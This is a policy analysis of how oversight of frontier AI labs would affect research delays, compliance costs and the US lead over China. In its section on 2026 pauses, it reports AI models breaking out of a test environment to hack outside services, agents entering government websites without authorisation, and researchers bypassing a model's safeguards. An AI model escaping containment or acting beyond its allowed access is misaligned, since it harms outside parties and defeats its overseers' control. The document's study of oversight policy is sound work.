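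About half of the estimated delay from a 14-day wait comes after AI research has become fully automated. This fits the formula, because once AI does the research, a slightly better model speeds up the work more, and researchers lose more by having to use the old one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence, a still more distant goal, by 126 days, which is in the same range as Lifland's figures for white-collar work.

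Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and gives medians from wide distributions, so a much shorter or longer delay would be compatible with the results. No lab has yet automated its research completely, so nobody can check the later part of the simulation against experience. If human judgement or a shortage of chips keeps holding research back, new models will speed it up less than the simulation assumes and waits will delay labs less, but if new models speed up research more than assumed, waits will delay labs more.

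By contrast, Lifland uses the simulation to estimate that Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the postponement affects only pretraining, not the company's other research and development. Researchers can keep improving their methods, and the training run should benefit from those improvements when it starts. By these estimates, a two-week rule that applied to every model would set a lab back several times as long as a single six-week postponement.

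### The voluntary delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the second half of 2026 without a law requiring it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also cut off research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume.

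The disruption lasted longer than two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety research had priority in the move. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how many weeks it had lost.

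OpenAI paused training in September after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training. The training pause therefore lasted about a month.

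OpenAI used the pause to make repairs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments for training and set its strongest models to look for ways out of them. If a regulator had ordered the same pause, it would have added delay only if it lasted past the day OpenAI felt ready to resume. Estimates of the delay from heavy oversight can easily overlook that a careful company would make some of the required pauses anyway. Supporters could also argue that inspectors would have saved OpenAI time if they had found the weak containment before July, but nobody knows whether they would have found it.

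No accident prompted Anthropic's delays. Amodei wrote that the company postponed pretraining "proactively", and it will extend the delay if its security and safety work isn't far enough along by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Parekh adds that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. Moving those people may well slow Anthropic's capabilities research more than the six-week postponement does, though no published estimate separates the two effects.

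These episodes show that a leading lab can stop important work for weeks while continuing much of its other research. They are poor evidence of how much a legal rule would slow a lab down, because nobody can observe when the next models would have arrived without the pauses, and the companies chose what to stop and for how long. Anthropic calls its measures experiments and can abandon them if they become too burdensome. Its 14-day wait was only days old at the start of December, too recent to have produced any results.

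Amodei considers six weeks a lot of time, according to Parekh, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's figure is only two or three days, but it concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and a company also cares about when its next product goes on sale. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that labs recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. Six weeks is a large part of that time. A waiting period on internal research wouldn't shorten those months, since the company could sell the new model from the first day, although later models would reach the market somewhat later.

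To show how little time a 14-day wait would add, Häggström assumes that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach an AI that it can no longer stop. Six waits would then delay that AI by 84 days. He calls this optimistic, since there may be fewer generations left. He also assumes no progress during the waits, which means setting s0 to zero in the formula. That assumption is generous to Anthropic, because with the illustrative speeds of 1.5 and 2, six waits would add only 21 days.

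Lifland is more favourable. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and Häggström both think delays of weeks are inadequate for safety. If they are right that such delays are small, opponents of oversight can't treat a 14-day wait as a disaster for American competitiveness. Opponents have a much better case against the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. He is unwilling to impose that wait on Anthropic unless its competitors have to wait too.

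## How much money and staff would oversight cost?

Oversight costs money even if it never delays research, because somebody has to run the tests, write the reports and answer the regulator's questions. Supporters say this is cheap for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips. The available estimates mostly support that claim, but they leave out some of the costs that worry companies most.

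### What the estimates cover

California's fiscal analyses of SB 53 are a poor guide to the cost of oversight because they estimate only the state's costs. The state Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). That analysis covers the July version of the bill, which required yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators then dropped the audits and had incident reports go to a different agency, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), on the final bill, repeats the figures. Its only information on companies' costs is the claim by the bill's sponsors that the requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily.

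New York charges large developers pro rata assessments to fund the office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If that office cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000.

The US Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that a reporting rule it proposed that September would take 5,000 hours of work a year for all companies together. The rule would have required quarterly reports from any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or owned a very large computing cluster. Companies would also have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions about their training plans, security and test results. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI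 legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours among 15 companies and gets 333 each, about two months' work for one person. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

The notice gives no basis for the 5,000-hour figure, and three trade groups told the department it was much too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and got first-year estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but they hardly affect the answer. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that economists working for California assumed for a privacy rule, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000. The highest figure Rinehart found was $815,500 a year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company. Official estimates of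 paperwork are unreliable in both directions. A 2018 review by Congress's audit office found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

The most detailed estimate for the EU is in the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a think tank. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the rules then under negotiation. It assumes that each model needs five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The estimated cost rises from about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations to €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The investment needed to build the model rises much faster, from €61 million to €2 billion, so the cost of compliance falls from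 1.34 per cent of the investment to 0.07 per cent.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its estimate helps its case by dividing the cost of compliance by a total that includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million. Compliance would be roughly 1.5 per cent of that, which is about 20 times The Future Society's share but still small.

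Some estimates are much higher. The European Commission expected the AI Act to add 6 to 10 per cent to investment in high-risk systems, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to 17 per cent, or €400,000. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, and many cost little to develop. The 17 per cent figure would be misleading for a frontier lab, because €400,000 is only 0.02 per cent of a €2 billion investment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

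### A worked example

Suppose a law required a company to assess every frontier model it used internally, report each quarter, and host embedded evaluators at its own expense. The prices in this example are deliberately high. It allows $1.5 million for each researcher, since the best ones receive valuable shares on top of their salaries. By comparison, Encina Advisors (2024), analyzing an earlier California bill, put average pay in one AI-related research industry at $215,968 a year, and the highest salary The Future Society found in Anthropic's job advertisements was about €425,000.

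| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and compliance staff | 20 people at $400,000 | $8 million |
| Researchers who test models and write assessments | 20 people at $1.5 million | $30 million |
| Embedded evaluators | 10 people at $600,000 | $6 million |
| Other outside testing | 6 models at $1 million | $6 million |
| Total | | $50 million |

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion a year at the same pace. The estimated cost of $50 million is about 0.07 per cent of that. Actual costs would have to be nearly 14 times the estimate to reach 1 per cent.

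Computing is a much larger expense. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that computing accounts for most of what AI companies spend. If Anthropic spends about as much as it earns and half of that goes on computing, its computing costs $34 billion a year, and oversight adds 0.15 per cent to that. The percentage is higher when oversight is compared with the cost of training a single model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts individual training programmes for 2026's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and $50 million is 10 per cent of a $500 million programme. But this comparison exaggerates the burden, because the $50 million pays for a year's oversight of six models.

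A smaller developer could manage with fewer people, but the number would not fall in proportion to its revenue. With five compliance staff, five researchers, two evaluators and two models a year, it would pay $12.7 million at the same prices.

| Developer | Revenue per year | Oversight cost per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its third-quarter pace | $68 billion | $50 million | 0.07% |
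| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | $12.7 million | 2.5% |
| Start-up | $50 million | $12.7 million | 25% |

The mid-sized developer pays about 35 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does, and the start-up would probably have to stop training frontier models or find new investors.

The total would change much more if the law also required specific safeguards. If a tenth of the $34 billion in computing were spent on work that needed monitoring like OpenAI's, the 20 per cent overhead would come to $680 million a year, or 1 per cent of revenue. Legislators who want cheap oversight should therefore worry less about the number of reports than about requirements that use computing power.

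### How thresholds exempt small firms

California uses two tests, compute and revenue, to spare small firms. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The fuller duties, including the quarterly summaries on internal use, apply only if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its lab in a subsidiary. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York originally defined large developers by compute, but its final act uses revenue too. The start-up in the example would therefore owe none of the $12.7 million under either law.

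The EU sets its threshold lower, at 10^25 operations, and applies its strictest duties regardless of a company's revenue. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros, and says only a handful of companies do it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Epoch AI's public estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 more above 10^25. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't disclose how much compute they use.

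A revenue test can miss a lab that uses its models almost entirely internally. A well-funded lab that sold nothing and kept its best model for its own research could spend billions of dollars, still fall below $500 million in revenue, and so be exempt from the internal-use summaries.

Compute thresholds have a different weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that they place the burden on the large companies best able to bear it only while better models need bigger training runs. If smaller companies can reach the frontier by other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer, regulators will either miss those companies or lower the threshold and burden them.

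### What the estimates leave out

Paying the 20 researchers in the example costs $30 million, but a lab may lose more than that by taking them off other work. Few people understand a new model well enough to judge whether it could evade its controls, and those people could otherwise be improving the next model. The loss is smaller if the lab would do the oversight anyway. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

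SB 53 is also cheap because it requires little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues for stricter rules, points out that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about a risk, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The law's low cost therefore doesn't show that a stronger one would be equally cheap.

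Companies also fear that reports will leak their secrets. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". It included how each lab protects its model weights, so anyone who stole it would have a guide to the labs' defences. The federal law behind the proposal forbids publication of confidential business information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The state laws limit the damage from a leak by requiring only summaries, which would reveal little to a rival. But officials in both states can pass the reports to other parts of government, as Kwon and Casper note. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents, though ZwillGen, a law firm, warns them against redacting so much that the disclosure loses its purpose.

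An embedded evaluator sees far more than a summary, and could later take a job with a competitor. Supporters point to bank examiners, who read the confidential files of the largest American banks. Federal law makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal a bank's borrowers without permission. But an efficient training method might help a rival for years, much longer than the details of a loan, which soon go out of date. Still, labs already take this risk with their own staff, who often move between competitors, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so ten evaluators under strict rules add little risk. A law could reduce it further by barring evaluators from working for other labs for a year or two.

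Written assessments also create legal risk. If a researcher writes that a model might break out of its test environment and it then does, people who suffer losses can use the document to argue that the company knew of the danger. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, but damages in a lawsuit have no such cap. Fear of lawsuits could also make assessments vaguer, which would defeat their purpose. Banking law again offers a partial solution, since a bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. That protects legal advice but probably not an ordinary technical assessment. A legislator could extend the protection to safety assessments, but this would make it harder for victims to prove their case. Companies that already write candid assessments face much of this risk today, and a record of careful work can also help a company defend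 itself.

When the industry and the White House discuss the costs of oversight, they most often mention differing state rules. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the California and New York acts are prime targets, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the two acts treat internal use almost identically, so a company could presumably send nearly the same summary to both states. New York will also accept incident reports made under federal rules that its regulator judges substantially equivalent, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois is the main exception because it requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS. If ten states each required their own evaluator, the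 cost of outside testing in the example would rise from $6 million to $60 million. That would still be under 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, but staff would have to explain the same model to ten evaluators.

Light duties may also grow heavier. MultiState notes that New York's act lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements, and ARI wants outside audits. A company that accepts reporting today could reasonably expect proposals for audits next year and for approvals after that. So far, though, states have often made their proposals lighter. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown mechanism and outside audits, and its successor was much lighter. Both California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation before finishing their acts. CSIS concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice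 became law. However, the record is short, and most of it predates the accidents of summer 2026. Companies can protect themselves better by pressing for clear limits in the statute than by opposing reports that cost them almost nothing.

### What data protection law did to smaller firms

Opponents can point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on handling personal data that took effect in May 2018 and proved expensive. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared funding for European and American technology ventures before and after that date. Relative to the American ventures, the European ones closed 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6 per cent less. The comparison assumes that investment in the two regions would otherwise have moved in parallel. The study also covers a short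 period, so some investors may have delayed deals rather than abandoned them.

The effect on apps was larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Because a simple count gives unused and popular apps equal weight, they also modelled the loss to users, and estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

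These are serious costs, but they fell on a very different group of companies from frontier AI developers. The GDPR applies to a two-person app developer as well as to Google, and a legal bill of a few thousand euros can wipe out a small app's profit. California's economists estimated that one risk assessment under the state's privacy rules would cost only $6,768, but the total comes to $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law have to do one. By contrast, the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours would cost the whole frontier AI industry about $500,000 at a lawyer's wage.

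Large companies may even gain from a rule that burdens every company. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for EU users. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018. This supports Luria's warning that regulation can protect the largest labs from competitors, but it gives little reason to expect reporting duties to slow those labs down.

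The GDPR evidence is more relevant to heavy oversight. The law both required paperwork and restricted what companies could do with data, and the studies of investment and apps can't separate the two effects. A waiting period or a compute cap would similarly restrict what a lab could do with its own model. Investors might hesitate to fund a billion-dollar training run that an official could stop, which would hurt a lab that depends on outside capital more than it would hurt Google. Nobody has measured this effect for companies of this size, and it can't be estimated from data on app developers.

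## How large is the US lead, and what sustains it?

A two-week delay matters far more to a country that is a month ahead than to one that is a year ahead. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though a Chinese model released in July looked much closer on some tests.

### The measurements

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some with private questions. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. The news site The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has made a similar estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can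 download and run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best public American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models of equal ability | About 6 months overall, about 4 in cyber skills |
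| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| British institute, from The Decoder | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 was only seven weeks old, based on the release dates in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Axios made the strongest claim in its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argued that China had caught up, according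 to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Other tests don't support that conclusion. K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding (the visible part of websites), where people vote for the result they prefer. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. K3 also performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). So it was probably much further behind in mathematics and hacking than on the general index, where it trailed by weeks.

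The latest reports disagree too. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, because one measures the gap in scores and the other in months.

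### How a score becomes a number of months

CAISI measures the lag with a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which in April came from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then plots ability against release date and draws a trend line through the leading American models. The lag of a Chinese model is the time between when that line reached the model's ability and when the model came out.

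DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. This large gap amounts to only eight months of American progress.

A small error in a model's score can change the estimated US lead by months. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score ran from 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached the bottom of that range in January and xAI's Grok 4 had passed the top in July, so the lag could have been anywhere from about five to about ten months.

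The conversion to months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. If American progress doubles in speed, the same difference in ability takes half as many months to cover, so China appears to catch up even though the difference hasn't shrunk. Epoch AI finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models has averaged eight index points since January 2026, which it counts as four months. About the same number of points separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

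Some estimates give the US lead over China as a percentage gap in performance. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's annual AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Such small gaps can understate the lead, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for every leading model. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97 per cent on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 got 100, but they got 44 and 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language.

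### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months. Private test questions matter because public ones may have been in a model's training data.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can make the model's results vary more from test to test. The model should improve most at the kinds of task those answers cover, and less at unfamiliar ones. The Decoder offers this as a possible reason for K3's weak results at exploiting software flaws. If so, an average over popular benchmarks overstates a distilled model's overall ability.

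These estimates mostly compare released models, so internal use makes the true lead even harder to judge. Fable 5 became publicly available 37 days before Moonshot released K3. But Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March, when the company polled them about it. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that the public got Mythos only in June, in the form of Fable. Measured from March, the gap to K3 was at least three and a half months, and K3 still trailed Fable.

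Government restrictions can also make the gap between public models look smaller by holding back a release, while the lab's own researchers can keep using the model. Fortune reports that in 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards, and told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first.

Chinese labs may also have unreleased models. Anthropic thinks they are moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. The US lead could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between public models, and outsiders can't tell which. An American rule that seems tolerable given the public gap could use up more or less of the lead than expected. American labs have more computing power to run large unreleased models, so they probably have a bigger hidden lead than Chinese labs do,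 but that is a guess.

### Chips, money, people and export controls

Compute is by far the clearest American advantage. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used public documents and satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment. Horinger has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest data centre had about that much capacity in August 2024, two years before Horinger did.

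The gap between these sites will probably widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than double its size in August 2026. The record for a single site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about sixfold over the same period.

One site is a poor measure of a country, and the national gap looks somewhat smaller. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. China is shorter of chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity there, against 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that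 Huawei makes about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Export controls limit Huawei's access to the tools it needs to catch up. Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each gigabyte.

A change in export policy could quickly reduce the US lead. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 at the earliest. Sales on that scale would affect the lead far more than any reporting duty would.

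American labs also have more money. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. These figures exclude state funding, which is large in China. Z.ai's revenue in all of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and Anthropic took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026. But investors have begun to fund Chinese labs. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January to $65 billion in July.

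Talent explains less of the lead. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China, calls China's researchers world-class. China publishes more AI papers than any other country, and the Stanford index found that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen steeply.

US labs have ten times the compute of Chinese labs but lead by only a few months, which is odd. Chinese labs may use their chips more efficiently, or extra compute may bring smaller and smaller gains. Chinese labs may also be learning from American work, in which case the lead depends partly on how much of that work they can see.

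### How much of the lead would oversight use up?

The table compares the estimated delays with leads of four and eight months. The delay for the assessment is based on the illustrative speeds of 1.5 and 2, and the delays for waiting periods are Lifland's medians for his two milestones.

| Form of oversight | Estimated delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and embedded evaluators, while work continues | Close to none | Close to none | Close to none |
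| Three-week assessment before internal use | About 5 days per model | 4% | 2% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 12–23% | 6–12% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 50–125% | 25–63% |
| Power to block training or use | No fixed limit | Up to all of it | Up to all of it |

Only the long waiting period and the blocking power would clearly use up a large share of the US lead. A 14-day wait is an intermediate case. If the United States were only 37 days ahead, even that wait could use up between a third and three-quarters of the lead, so the China argument is much stronger for anyone who thinks K3 has caught up. If the United States secured the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic considers possible, a five-month delay would use up at most about 40 per cent of it.

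These percentages are rough because Lifland's delays build up over the years before each milestone, and the lead may be quite different by then. The table also assumes that Chinese labs continue at full speed while American ones wait, which many supporters of oversight dispute.

### Would China slow down too?

Followers can learn from a leader's outputs, publications and stolen secrets. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data. The committee wants to penalise that extraction, and Anthropic, which makes similar claims, sells the models that Chinese labs copy, so both have a stake in the claim. Sheehan offers a less partisan explanation, that Chinese labs rely on distillation because China is short of computing power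 and copying an answer takes less of it than working it out.

Oversight would affect these channels differently. A waiting period on internal use would hamper distillation only once it began to delay later releases, and it wouldn't stop rivals from using papers that are already public. A thief who copies an unreleased model gets the part of the lead that can't be copied through distillation, so rules that make labs protect such models could preserve more of the lead than they use up. Suppose better security shortens a four-month lead by two weeks, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The security is worth having if it cuts the chance of that theft by more than about 12 percentage points.

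Opponents reply that a follower closes the gap whenever the leader slows down. A simple model can show when this is true. Let v be the speed of American progress and r the speed at which Chinese labs would progress with nothing to copy. Suppose that copying also lets them close a fixed fraction, k, of the remaining gap every month. Their total speed is then r + k × gap. The gap stops changing when this equals v, at a size of (v − r)/k. Dividing by v turns it into months:

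lag = (1/k) × (1 − r/v)

If Chinese labs could make no progress alone, r is zero and the lag is 1/k months however fast the US moves. A US slowdown would then narrow the gap in ability, but Chinese labs would still reach each level of ability just as long after US labs as before. If Chinese labs can make some progress alone, r is above zero and the lag shrinks as v, the speed of US progress, falls.

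Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and a rule slows American research by 5 per cent, roughly what a 14-day wait on every model might do. If Chinese labs could make no progress alone (r = 0), the lag eventually returns to six months. It falls to 5.7 months if they could manage half the American pace alone, and to 4.7 months if they could manage 80 per cent. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on knowing how fast China could progress by itself.

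K3 suggests that Chinese labs would still make considerable progress without American models to learn from. It beat every American model at front-end coding, which a copy should rarely do. Moonshot also had only 37 days to learn from Fable 5, probably too few to shape a model of K3's size very much, though it could have used earlier American models for longer. K3's poor results in mathematics and cyber tasks point the other way. Chinese models' cyber skills have risen alongside those of American models since early 2025 but stayed below them. That pattern would appear if Chinese progress depended on American models, but also if the two countries were improving independently at the same speed.

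Changes in the supply of American outputs would provide better evidence. Ahmed links the possible nine-month lag to a crackdown on distillation, but also to export controls and immature Chinese chips, so a slowdown alone would not show which one caused it. If Chinese progress fell soon after labs blocked distillation, while the supply of chips stayed constant, that would support the view that Chinese labs depend on American outputs. The American pauses of 2026 offer another test. Opponents will have a good case if K3's successors arrive on schedule and come closer to the frontier, but the case for dependence will be stronger if they are late as well.

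### China's own self-improving AI

Chinese labs are interested in using AI to do AI research, and China's independent speed could rise if they succeed. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told officials and investors at a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow reports that Luo said developers had begun to see a practical path to it. These remarks indicate a direction, but they are much weaker evidence than METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic and don't establish how much research Chinese models already do.

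A shortage of chips would limit how much Chinese labs gain from automated AI research, because running experiments takes compute. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs already name scarce compute as a main constraint. But automated research might also find ways to train good models with fewer chips, which would help Chinese labs most.

An American waiting period wouldn't immediately give Chinese labs the better model for research. Under a 90-day wait on every improvement, American researchers would work with a model about three months out of date. If China is six months behind, that model would still be about three months ahead of the best one Chinese researchers have. If China is only seven weeks behind, Chinese researchers would have the better model for nearly half the wait.

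## Does China oversee its labs' in-house work?

The estimates of how much of its lead the United States would lose assume that Chinese labs work at full speed while American labs wait. They would be wrong if Beijing also delayed its own labs' research. China regulated AI earlier than the United States and in more detail, but its binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, and the most important one exempts models that a lab uses only internally.

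### How the binding rules work

China governs AI through a series of narrow regulations rather than a single law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has led these regulations, starting with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in January 2023. The regulation that matters most to frontier labs is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023.

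In China, a company that wants to put a chatbot online must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the model must also answer thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting subversion to age discrimination, and that at least 90 per cent of its answers must be "correct". The company has to screen its training data in a similar way.

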